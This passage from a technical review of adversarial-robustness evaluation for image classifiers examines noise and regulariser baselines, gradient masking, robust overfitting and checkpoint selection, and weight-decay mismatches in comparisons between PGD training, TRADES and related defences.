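The linear classifier from the previous section shows why random noise does so little. Adding ±ε at random to each input value changes the margin by a sum of terms ±εwᵢ, which mostly cancel. The sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An attacker who picks every sign can change the margin by ε‖w‖₁. If all 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier had the same absolute size, ‖w‖₁ would be √3072, or about 55, times ‖w‖₂. The change caused by random noise would then have to be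 about 55 standard deviations from its average to match the attacker's. About half of the noisy images would be easier to classify than the originals.

Later experiments gave similar results. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that training with several types of random noise instead of adversarial images did not help against adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues trained MNIST networks with Gaussian noise, using standard deviations from 0.3 to 1.0, and attacked them with forty-step PGD at ε = 0.3. The best kept 13.68% accuracy, compared with 93.20% for the PGD-trained network.

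For an FGSM defence, ±ε noise is a closer placebo than uniform noise, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε and uniform noise has an average size of only ε/2. PGD perturbations also contain intermediate values, so for a PGD defence the experimenter could compute the real perturbation and then flip the sign of each entry at random. This would preserve the size of every change and the amount of computation. The flips would also break up any smooth patterns in the perturbation, so this placebo removes slightly more than the harmful direction.

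### Label smoothing and logit squeezing as replacements for adversarial training

The strongest claims for undefended networks concern regularisers that act on the output. According to Shafahi and colleagues, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow noticed in 2016 that label smoothing made networks harder to attack. Kannan and colleagues introduced logit squeezing in 2018. It penalises large logits, which are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. Shafahi and colleagues combined each method with Gaussian noise and proposed the combinations as replacements for adversarial training.

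Their argument starts from a linear estimate of the smallest perturbation that flips a label. If z_y is the logit of the true class and z_k that of another class, the estimate is

ε_L = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap, or how far ahead the true class is. The denominator measures how fast an attacker can close that gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both quantities, but shrinks the denominator much more. They wondered whether forcing the logits to be small would also shrink the gradients.

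This can fail because shrinking all the logits together leaves ε_L unchanged. Label smoothing alone came close to this. On MNIST, its clean accuracy was above 99% at every strength tried, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. Logit squeezing without noise also scored 0.00% under PGD, but that network's clean accuracy was only 64%. Its training had clearly gone wrong, so it is not a fair test of the method.

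Combining label smoothing with noise gave a very different result. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gave about 11% accuracy under PGD, label smoothing at a strength of 0.75 gave 0%, and the two together gave 78%. Someone who tested each regulariser separately would have dismissed both, so the undefended arms should include at least one that combines several regularisers.

On CIFAR-10, combining logit squeezing with noise seemed to beat adversarial training, the standard defence. A WRN-28-10 trained this way had 90.49% accuracy on clean images and 49.73% under twenty-step PGD, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.25% and 45.84%. (Each PGD score is the lower of two, one from PGD with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on the logit gap.) If those numbers were right, adversarial training would be hard to justify, since the undefended network was more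 accurate on both clean and attacked images and took less compute to train.

The squeezed network's lead of almost four points over the PGD-trained network disappeared under a longer attack. When Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 45.33% at 40 steps, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. The PGD-trained network scores 44.04% under the full AutoAttack, only 1.8 points below its twenty-step score. The squeezed network was therefore at least three points behind, and AutoAttack would probably have lowered its score further. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that their network was less robust under the long attack, but still recommended the method for its speed, clean accuracy and resistance to weaker attacks.

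Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already found that logit squeezing, as Kannan and colleagues proposed it, made adversarial examples harder to find "without providing actual robustness". They also found that results under PGD depended heavily on the attack's settings. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network's real robustness is still unclear, because the 1,000-step attack shows only that it was at most 41%.

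Shafahi and colleagues also reported that logit squeezing beat adversarial training on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Under 200 steps of PGD, the squeezed network had 26.00% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 16.50%. However, the adversarial training used only two PGD steps, and Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven often produces gradient masking unless one takes special care. The gap is probably due more to the weak adversarial training than to logit squeezing.

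Fischer and Alemi made a similar claim for their own regulariser, the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB). It adds noise near the network's output and pulls the internal representation of each image towards the average for its class. Many of their CEB networks beat the PGD-trained network at 8/255 without any adversarial training. However, their CIFAR-10 tests used twenty-step PGD, the same attack that overstated the squeezed network's accuracy by nearly nine points. The effect also depended on removing batch normalisation, since CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under attack. Without AutoAttack scores, the result isn't good evidence that regularisation can replace the defence.

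### How to test for gradient masking

PGD climbs the loss surface around an image. It can fail if the surface is flat or has many small peaks where it gets stuck, or if the slope at the image points away from the nearest error. Tests for gradient masking check for results that would be very unlikely if PGD were finding the worst perturbation.

**More steps and restarts.** Once PGD has nearly found the worst perturbation, more steps or restarts should make little difference. Nine random starts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy from 52.30% to 49.86% under the cross-entropy loss, with no change between the eighth and the ninth, so the network looked fine on this test. Only longer runs with the logit-gap loss revealed the problem, perhaps because every restart had been as short as the first. It's therefore worth increasing both the number of steps and the number of restarts.

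Attacks using cross-entropy and the logit-gap loss gave scores about one point apart for the PGD-trained network. For a network with strong label smoothing and noise, accuracy fell from 53.93% under cross-entropy to 40.68% under the logit-gap loss, and for another it fell from 46.82% to 19.27%. This makes sense, because label smoothing directly changes how cross-entropy behaves near the training images. Mixup also softens the labels, so a mixup arm should be tested with both losses too.

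One label-smoothed network kept 33.21% accuracy under twenty-step PGD but only 1.11% under FGSM, a weaker attack. The FGSM perturbations were within PGD's permitted range, so PGD had failed to find them. Adversarial images made for a different network also lowered accuracy further than PGD did, to 10%. Guessing would give the same accuracy, so the training run may have been faulty, but the PGD score was too high either way.

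**Gradient-free attacks.** If Square Attack fools the network on images that PGD could not break, the gradients were misleading. Its failure on those images is much weaker evidence that the gradients were reliable, because it may have had too few queries. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) limited Square Attack to 500 queries per image, and a plainly trained network kept 26% accuracy at 8/255, where white-box attacks reduce accuracy to almost zero. The version in AutoAttack has ten times as many queries.

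**Larger radii.** An attacker who can change every pixel completely must be able to reduce accuracy to zero. The squeezed network's accuracy did fall to 0.00% at 255/255, which Shafahi and colleagues took as evidence that PGD was working properly. But at 50/255 it was still 14.48%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. The networks and attacks differ, but it's hard to believe that a network without adversarial training could tolerate perturbations three times as large. More likely, PGD was missing adversarial examples at 50/255. A plot of accuracy against radius is therefore more informative than the accuracy at 255/255 alone.

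In an **adaptive attack**, the tester studies the method and designs an attack around whatever might obstruct the gradient. One example is the PGD variant that reversed MeanSparse's apparent gain. For a squeezed network, the tester would attack the logits directly and use many small steps. No checklist can replace this work, since each new method may obstruct gradients in its own way. However, a control arm with standard regularisation usually needs only the other tests.

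Defended networks can mask gradients too. MART is a variant of adversarial training whose loss treats misclassified and correctly classified images differently. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART and extra data, and its accuracy was 71.08% under twenty-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger mixture of attacks. They also ran a matched comparison of MART and PGD training on WRN-28-10. Under the stronger attacks, MART's accuracy was 1.13 points higher than PGD training's without extra data and 0.16 points lower with it.

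A weak attack can even reverse the ranking of two arms. Gowal and colleagues also ran PGD training using a margin loss (the gap between the best wrong logit and the true one) instead of cross-entropy to generate the training perturbations. The change appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.87% to 54.72% under forty-step PGD with the same margin loss, but under the stronger attacks it lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.79%. Training was otherwise identical, so a more careful baseline would not have caught the error.

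### Where ordinary training choices do affect robustness

Regularisation can still matter a good deal without a defence when the perturbation radius is small. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the image. Each update searches for nearby weights with a high loss and adjusts the network to reduce the loss there, which favours solutions where small weight changes do little harm. Yihao Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that SAM gave some robustness to small perturbations without reducing clean accuracy, and had suggested that it leads networks to learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a 100-step PGD attack that targeted a chosen wrong class.

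| Radius | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

SAM gained 12.6 points at 1/255 and nothing at 8/255. All of these scores are probably somewhat high, because the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. But that can't explain the 61-point gap in the bottom row.

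Crawford and colleagues also offer an explanation for the pattern. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial image made for one network also changed the output of the copies. When it didn't, they called the image an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a flaw specific to one set of weights. When it did, the attacker had probably exploited patterns in the data that all the networks had learned to rely on. At 1/255, 23.1% of the successful attacks on the standard network barely changed the copies' output, compared with 0.5% for SAM. But exploiting the shared patterns took an average perturbation of about 3/255 for both networks, compared with about 13/255 for the adversarially trained network. SAM seems to remove the bugs but not the larger weakness, which is the reliance on shared patterns. Crawford and colleagues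 state that this explanation assumes the copies are a good stand-in for what any network would learn from the data.

Random corruptions are another case where undefended training can help. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) introduced a regulariser that trains the network's average output under Gaussian noise to match the correct label. On CIFAR-10, it made a small network twice as robust to such noise as the best noise augmentation they tried did. They compared only networks with similar clean accuracy. This matters because their measure counts unchanged predictions, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score.

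Alfadly and colleagues tested with noise whose standard deviation was at most 0.5, half the range from black to white. A worst-case perturbation of 8/255 can be more severe than that. In the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, it moves the margin by as much as one standard deviation of the shift caused by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.74 on each input, well over the full range. Alfadly and colleagues ran no adversarial attack, so their results don't show robustness to one.

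The same caution applies to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate fell by about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data, and it also fell with model size. The study used six kinds of attack: random perturbations, two types of geometric mask, altered objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style. None used gradients or kept within a fixed norm, so the study did not test robustness at 8/255 and does not show whether more data could replace a defence at that bound.

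Ordinary training settings matter most when the attacker can't see inside the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images on substitute networks and hopes that they also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and learns from its outputs. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without any defence and varied one training setting at a time. They tested each network on 1,000 images per attack at 8/255 and averaged the results over three training runs. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, had a large effect.

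| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from its default to 0.0001 raised accuracy under transfer attack by 48 points and halved accuracy under query attack. Zimmer and Karame explain both effects by how smoothly a network's loss changes around an image. A low learning rate makes the loss change more abruptly. Adversarial images made on smoother substitute models transfer poorly to such a network, but an attacker who can query it directly finds errors more easily. Weaker weight decay likewise helped against transfer attacks, while stronger decay helped against query attacks.

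The transfer result may be partly an artefact of the substitutes. All ten used default training settings, so a target trained with a very different learning rate was bound to be less like them. An attacker who guessed this could also train substitutes at low learning rates, which might remove some of the 48 points.

Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of settings for a good compromise. The best single network had 87% clean accuracy, 51% accuracy under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. Adversarial training gave 86%, 69% and 68%. The adversarially trained networks used published recipes with their own data augmentation, so the gap is not entirely due to the defence, but tuning alone did not close it.

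Averaging several networks also helped against a weak attacker but not a strong one. Averaging the outputs of seven undefended networks raised accuracy under query attack from 26% to 40% at the default learning rate. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve MNIST networks and ran FGSM with the gradients of the whole ensemble, the error was 91.1%, no better than for one network.

An untuned baseline is most misleading under these weaker attacks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, a network trained with label smoothing and noise kept 71.58% accuracy under a seven-step transfer attack, while the PGD-trained network kept 63.39%. A paper that tests a new defence only with transfer attacks could therefore report a gain of many points over a default network, even though a different learning rate or some added noise would have produced a similar gain. When the attacker has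 full access to the weights at 8/255, the evidence so far suggests that undefended training is much less likely to explain a defence's score. The larger risk there is that the adversarially trained baseline was set up badly.

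## Fixing when training stops and how the checkpoint is chosen

An adversarially trained baseline can lose eight points of robust accuracy if it is trained for too long. Extra training rarely does harm in ordinary image classification, so researchers tend to train until the loss stops falling and keep the last weights. Rice and colleagues showed that this practice fails for adversarial training. The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during the run, can change robust accuracy more than the choice of defence.

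### Robust overfitting on the learning curve

Rice and colleagues repeated the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on a Wide ResNet of width 10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. They tracked robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

Robust error on the test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. This robust overfitting raised robust test error by 8.2 points.

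Robust test accuracy can fall during training while clean test accuracy improves, so monitoring only clean accuracy would miss the decline. Rice and colleagues report a clean error of 13.9% at the best checkpoint and 13.4% at the end of training. One of their runs on a smaller network, a ResNet-18 with the learning-rate drop moved to epoch 60, followed the same pattern. Between epochs 64 and 109, robust accuracy on the training images rose from 56% to 64% and clean test accuracy rose from 81% to 83%, while robust test accuracy fell from 52.6% to 48.1%.

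The loss varies with the dataset. At 8/255 it was 6.6 points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 4/255 it was 22.8 points, although the error was still fluctuating widely in the last epochs. The loss also varies with the radius. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared four radii on CIFAR-10 and found that overfitting was relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. A stopping epoch that suits one radius may therefore not suit another, and a favourable stopping rule can inflate a score more at 8/255 than at 2/255.

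Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't remove the problem. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on the ResNet-18, and the best checkpoint under each was worse than the best under the stepped schedule, which lowers the rate in sudden drops. With the stepped schedule, dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised it to 51.0%. Two arms with different schedules can therefore differ by several percentage points even if both stop at their best checkpoint.

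### How a stopping rule can pass for a defence

In the best-documented case, TRADES was compared with PGD training that had stopped at a different stage, and its published robust error of 43.4% looked like a large improvement. The TRADES paper describes a run of 100 epochs with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90. According to Rice and colleagues, the released code trains for only 76 epochs, stopping one epoch after the first drop. In their own 100-epoch run, the best checkpoint also came one epoch after the first drop.

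Rice and colleagues then ran TRADES to the end of the longer schedule that Mądry and colleagues had used, and its error rose to 50.6%. Their best checkpoint from plain PGD training had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the published TRADES result.

The 43.4% and the 43.2% come from slightly different attacks, however. Under the twenty-step attack from the TRADES paper, early-stopped PGD training had an error of 42.3%. The attack that Rice and colleagues wrote themselves was a little stronger, and it gives these four figures:

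| Training method | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

A paper that compares early-stopped TRADES with fully trained PGD would report a lead of 6.4 points for TRADES. That lead splits into two parts:

6.4 = 8.2 − 1.8

PGD training leads TRADES by 1.8 points when both methods use their best checkpoint. PGD training loses 8.2 points if it runs to the end, and TRADES leads by 0.8 when both methods do so. Comparing PGD training's best checkpoint with TRADES's final one gives PGD training a lead of 7.4 points, while the reverse gives TRADES a lead of 6.4. The same two training runs can therefore make either method look better, depending on which checkpoints are compared.

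Even the matched comparisons don't isolate the effect of the TRADES loss, because they rest on single runs and the published recipes for the two methods also differ in weight decay. TRADES keeps an advantage when such settings match (see the next section).

Reporting the last checkpoint for every arm isn't enough to prevent the mismatch, because the number of epochs can act as a stopping rule. Rice and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on single-step FGSM examples. A 200-epoch run had a best error of 53.7% and ended at 59.8%. A 50-epoch run, with a learning rate that rose and then fell back to zero, ended at 53.2%. The shorter run's length had the same effect as stopping early. Rice and colleagues note that they had to choose the length carefully, since too few epochs left the network undertrained and too many brought the overfitting back.

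Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on PGD training. Pang and colleagues likewise point to benchmarks in which most proposed improvements helped less than early stopping. The evidence supports the claim well for the size of published gains up to 2020. It doesn't show that the newer methods have no effect, because Rice and colleagues mostly compared their early-stopped baseline with other papers' reported scores, and a new loss could still add something on top of early stopping. But a gain of up to about eight points over a fully trained PGD baseline on CIFAR-10 is, by itself, little evidence for a defence.

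### Regularisers compared with early stopping

Early stopping is a form of regularisation, so Rice and colleagues tested whether other forms could have the same effect. They added each one to PGD training on a ResNet-18, tried a range of strengths and kept the best. One of them, cutout, blanks out a square patch of each training image. Another, semi-supervised learning, added 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labelled.

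| Added to PGD training | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training | Clean error, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (the chosen checkpoint) | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 19.0% |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2% | 47.1% | 17.2% |

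The error at the end of training with the ℓ2 penalty is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. The main text of both the preprint and the final conference version gives 55.2%. It also prints 55.2 as the difference between the best and final errors, which is clearly a misprint for 8.8. The preprint's appendix gives a final error of 51.4% but keeps the difference of 8.8, which fits only 55.2%. But the text also describes ℓ2 as the best explicit penalty, which would be false at 55.2%, since ℓ1 reached 53.0%. With either figure, training to the end with the ℓ2 penalty did much worse than early stopping.

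The ranking of the methods depends on the column. In the end-of-training column, early stopping ranks first, narrowly ahead of semi-supervised data. In the best-checkpoint column, semi-supervised data leads every other method by more than six points, and mixup, the ℓ2 penalty, cutout and plain early stopping are within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little.

This is because the columns test different things. The end-of-training column tests whether a regulariser can replace early stopping, and none of them clearly did. The best-checkpoint column tests whether it adds anything to early stopping, and only the extra data clearly improved robust error. Crediting a regulariser with a gain requires the best-checkpoint column, because the end-of-training column compares an arm that stopped early with arms that didn't, the same mistake as in the TRADES comparison.

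The first row's name, "Early stopping alone", is also slightly misleading. That arm already had weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the standard crops and flips, so the table measures what further regularisation adds to an ordinary recipe. The results, which come from single runs, also suggest that some of the regularisers reduced clean error, which the robust column does not show. At its best checkpoint, the cutout arm had the same robust error as the early-stopped arm but a clean error 1.8 points lower, and for the ℓ2 penalty the clean error was 3.3 points lower.

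The semi-supervised arm's robust test error moved over a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had settled. Rice and colleagues attribute most of the gap between its best and final scores to this fluctuation, and little of it to true overfitting. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters for this arm even without robust overfitting, and it can raise the arm's score more than it could for an arm with a steady curve.

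### The bias from selecting on test images

Apart from the chosen checkpoint at 46.9%, the "best" figures above are the lowest errors on the test set, so the same images were used to select the networks and to evaluate them. Some of the difference between two checkpoints is real, and some is luck with these particular 10,000 images. Selecting the lowest test error favours checkpoints that were lucky, so it tends to overstate robustness.

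If two equally robust checkpoints give different results on 5% of 10,000 test images, and each is right on about half of those, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of roughly √(0.05/10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. Picking the best of 200 checkpoints can add up several such chance differences, although neighbouring checkpoints are similar, which limits the total effect. A few tenths of a point is small compared with an eight-point overfitting loss, but some current papers claim gains of less than half a point.

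Rice and colleagues measured how much choosing the checkpoint by test error lowers the reported error. They held out 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and used only these to choose a checkpoint, which had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set. The best checkpoint by test error had 46.7%, so test-set selection made little difference in this case. But this was one run of one method, and test-set selection could understate the error more for methods whose scores fluctuate more between epochs.

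Selecting checkpoints on the test set can change how methods rank. *BiasBed* (2022), a study of texture bias (the tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture more than shape), compared each algorithm's best epoch on the test data with the epoch that had the best validation accuracy. On a test made of edge drawings, an algorithm called InfoDrop scored higher than another called pAdaIN with test-set selection (31.7% against 29.0%) but lower with validation-based selection (19.0% against 22.3%). These drops in accuracy are probably much larger than they would be on CIFAR-10, because its held-out images closely resemble its test images.

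Every arm must use the same rule, but a shared rule can still be unfair. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) re-examined systems that detect computer intrusions, using ten trained models for each of two designs, a graph neural network and a simpler linear one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave the graph neural network a large advantage. The two designs' averages were much closer with the final checkpoints, or with checkpoints selected on the test data. For six of the ten linear models, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was the first one evaluated.

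A robustness experiment can reduce this risk by choosing the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, which is what the paper reports, instead of the lowest loss. The losses in PGD training and TRADES have different terms, so each may reach its minimum at a different stage of training. The experimenter should also publish the epoch chosen for each arm. If an arm's checkpoint comes from the first few epochs or the last one, the selection rule may not have worked for that arm, or the arm may not have been trained for long enough.

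A larger held-out set makes checkpoint selection more reliable but leaves fewer images for training. With 1,000 held-out images, the standard deviation in the rough calculation above grows from 0.22 to 0.7 points, so selection can't reliably separate checkpoints that differ by a few tenths. That does little harm, because picking the worse of two such checkpoints lowers accuracy by only those few tenths. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports that robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 55.83% to 54.58% as the held-out set grew from 1,000 images to 8,000, and suggests that the smaller training set was the cause. In the same paper, three randomly drawn held-out sets gave robust accuracies between 52.01% and 52.36% under another attack. Every arm should therefore hold out the same images, so that neither the size of the set nor the draw can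 become a confound.

The 2023 experiment changed the held-out set and the training set together, so it can't show how much selection improves with more held-out images. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, kept the training runs and saved checkpoints fixed, varied only the amount of validation data, and evaluated each chosen checkpoint on separate test items. Researchers could do the same for adversarial training with little extra compute by saving every checkpoint and selecting with 250, 500 or 1,000 of the held-out images.

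### When a weak attack chooses the checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint on held-out images also requires an attack, and a quick one is convenient because it has to run after every epoch. But a quick attack can lead to a bad choice if the network masks its gradients, because the checkpoint with the highest score may be the one on which the attack fails most completely.

The clearest example is catastrophic overfitting, which affects training against a single-step attack. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes how a reasonably robust network can fall to 0% accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs while still resisting the FGSM examples it trains on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* followed such a collapse on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, but accuracy under three-step PGD rose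 to 86% as the network collapsed.

Selecting the checkpoint with three-step PGD would therefore have favoured the network that had lost its robustness over the robust one from an epoch earlier. If the final test also used three-step PGD, the paper would report 86% robust accuracy for a network with almost none. Testing with AutoAttack instead would give that checkpoint an accurate score near zero, but it would understate what the training method achieved, because the same run had produced a much better checkpoint.

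Multi-step training is much less prone to this sudden collapse, but a milder form of the bias can still occur. In the MART example from the previous section, twenty-step PGD overstated robust accuracy by about ten points. If the amount of gradient masking varies between epochs, that attack will tend to select checkpoints from epochs with more masking. An arm that doesn't mask gradients doesn't get inflated scores, so a weak selection attack can favour one arm even when both arms use it.

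Catastrophic and robust overfitting need different checks. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack can reveal catastrophic overfitting on the training images themselves. *Fast is better than free* ran PGD on a batch of training images to detect it and stop training in time. A weak attack would miss catastrophic overfitting even on held-out images. Robust overfitting happens under the same attack used in training and shows up only on images the network hasn't trained on, so a strong attack on training images would miss it.

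### A procedure for all arms

A stopping rule that deals with these problems takes four steps:

1. Before training, hold out the same 1,000 training images for every arm, and never train on them.
2. Give every arm the same schedule and save a checkpoint after every epoch. Continue until robust accuracy on the held-out images has clearly peaked in each arm.
3. After each epoch, attack the held-out images with PGD at the full radius, using at least ten steps and the same random starts. Choose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
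4. Run AutoAttack on the test set for the chosen checkpoint and the last checkpoint of every arm, and report both.

The extra ten-step PGD on 1,000 images takes only about 2% as much computation as an epoch of ten-step PGD training on the other 49,000. If an arm uses label smoothing or mixup, which can mislead attacks based on cross-entropy, it's worth repeating step 3 with the logit-gap loss for a few of the leading checkpoints.

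Some recent papers follow parts of this procedure. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) trained PGD, TRADES and MART networks for 110 epochs each, with the same learning-rate drops and weight decay, and chose each network's checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) used PGD results on validation images to decide when to stop training, and ran AutoAttack only on the final networks.

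In step 4, a lead at the chosen checkpoints is the evidence that a defence adds something to a properly stopped baseline. A lead only at the last checkpoints suggests that the defence mainly reduces robust overfitting. This can still help someone who can't spare images for validation, but early stopping gives the same benefit without a new method. The 0.8-point TRADES lead at the end of training, with no lead at the best checkpoint, would be a result of this kind if it held up over repeated runs with matched settings.

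Newer remedies for robust overfitting make it more important to report both scores. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists weight averaging alongside early stopping as a partial remedy. In the catastrophic-overfitting experiment, the running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD while the current weights collapsed. A method that includes such an average may look far better than its baseline at the last checkpoint solely because of the averaging. The stopping rule therefore has to specify whether it applies to the current or the averaged weights, and every arm has to use the same kind.

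## Matching weight decay and other training settings

Two arms with the same stopping rule can still differ in weight decay, batch size, optimiser and several smaller settings. Pang and colleagues collected these settings from the papers and released code of 21 adversarial-training methods for CIFAR-10. Nine methods used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Only three methods, one of them the original PGD training, matched one another on every setting in the survey.

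To find out how much these differences affect robustness, Pang and colleagues changed one setting at a time in PGD training. Their default recipe used a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the usual optimiser. It ran for 110 epochs, and the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 105. They reported results for the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD.

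### Two measurements of the weight-decay effect

Gowal and colleagues ran their own weight-decay experiment at about the same time. The robust scores below come from AutoAttack for WRN-34-10 and from their similar mixture of attacks for WRN-28-10.

| Weight decay | Clean, WRN-34-10 (Pang and colleagues) | Robust, WRN-34-10 | Clean, WRN-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | Robust, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
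| 0 | – | – | 78.69% | 45.74% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – | 84.95% | 49.34% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 46.43% | 85.04% | 50.72% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 48.72% | – | – |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | – | – | 85.16% | 50.44% |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | – | – | 79.47% | 47.61% |

In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, lowering the weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ reduced robust accuracy by 5.76 points and clean accuracy hardly at all. (They highlight a drop of more than seven points, from 56.60% to 49.45%, which they measured with ten-step PGD.) On the wider WRN-34-20, the same change reduced robust accuracy by nearly as much, 5.68 points. With the lower weight decay, this larger network's robust accuracy was 4.61 points below that of the smaller network with the higher weight decay.

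Gowal and colleagues found a difference of only 0.08 points between the same two values. They agree that 5 × 10⁻⁴ is a good choice and that using no weight decay is a bad one, but in their setup values between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻³ performed about equally well.

Neither paper explains the disagreement. The networks differ in depth, and although both teams first lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, Gowal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. The teams' software may also define weight decay differently, but a factor of two is too small to explain the gap, because Pang and colleagues still found a difference of 3.47 points between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. That factor can arise because *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) writes the penalty as λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and code that omits the ½ doubles the effect of the same λ.

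The TRADES results suggest that the measured benefit of higher weight decay depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and radius of 0.031, it scored 51.85%. The network that Zhang and colleagues released scores 53.08%, and its learning rate dropped at epoch 75 instead of 100. Pang and colleagues observed that networks with low weight decay overfit sooner, so a late drop probably hurts them more. With a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, TRADES averaged 54.28% over five runs, which is 2.43 points above the retrained network but only 1.20 above the released one.

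Pang and colleagues checked whether the learning-rate schedule explained the whole difference. For the two lower weight decays, they moved the learning-rate drops to epochs 40 and 45, before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched that of the network trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but robust accuracy was still lower. Weight decay therefore had an effect of its own in their setup, but the size of that effect shouldn't be assumed to apply to another lab's results.

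### Two methods at two weight decays

The same experiments show how weight decay can distort a comparison between defences. The table gives AutoAttack scores for WRN-34-10 at 8/255.

| | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Effect of higher weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% | +3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | +2.89 |
| Effect of TRADES | +2.22 | +1.64 | −0.58 (interaction) |

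TRADES beats PGD training by 2.22 points at the lower weight decay and by 1.64 points at the higher one. Raising the weight decay improves PGD training by 3.47 points and TRADES by 2.89, so it helps more than switching from PGD training to TRADES. The interaction is the change in the TRADES lead when the weight decay rises, 1.64 − 2.22 = −0.58 points. Subtracting the PGD gain from the TRADES gain gives the same number, 2.89 − 3.47 = −0.58.

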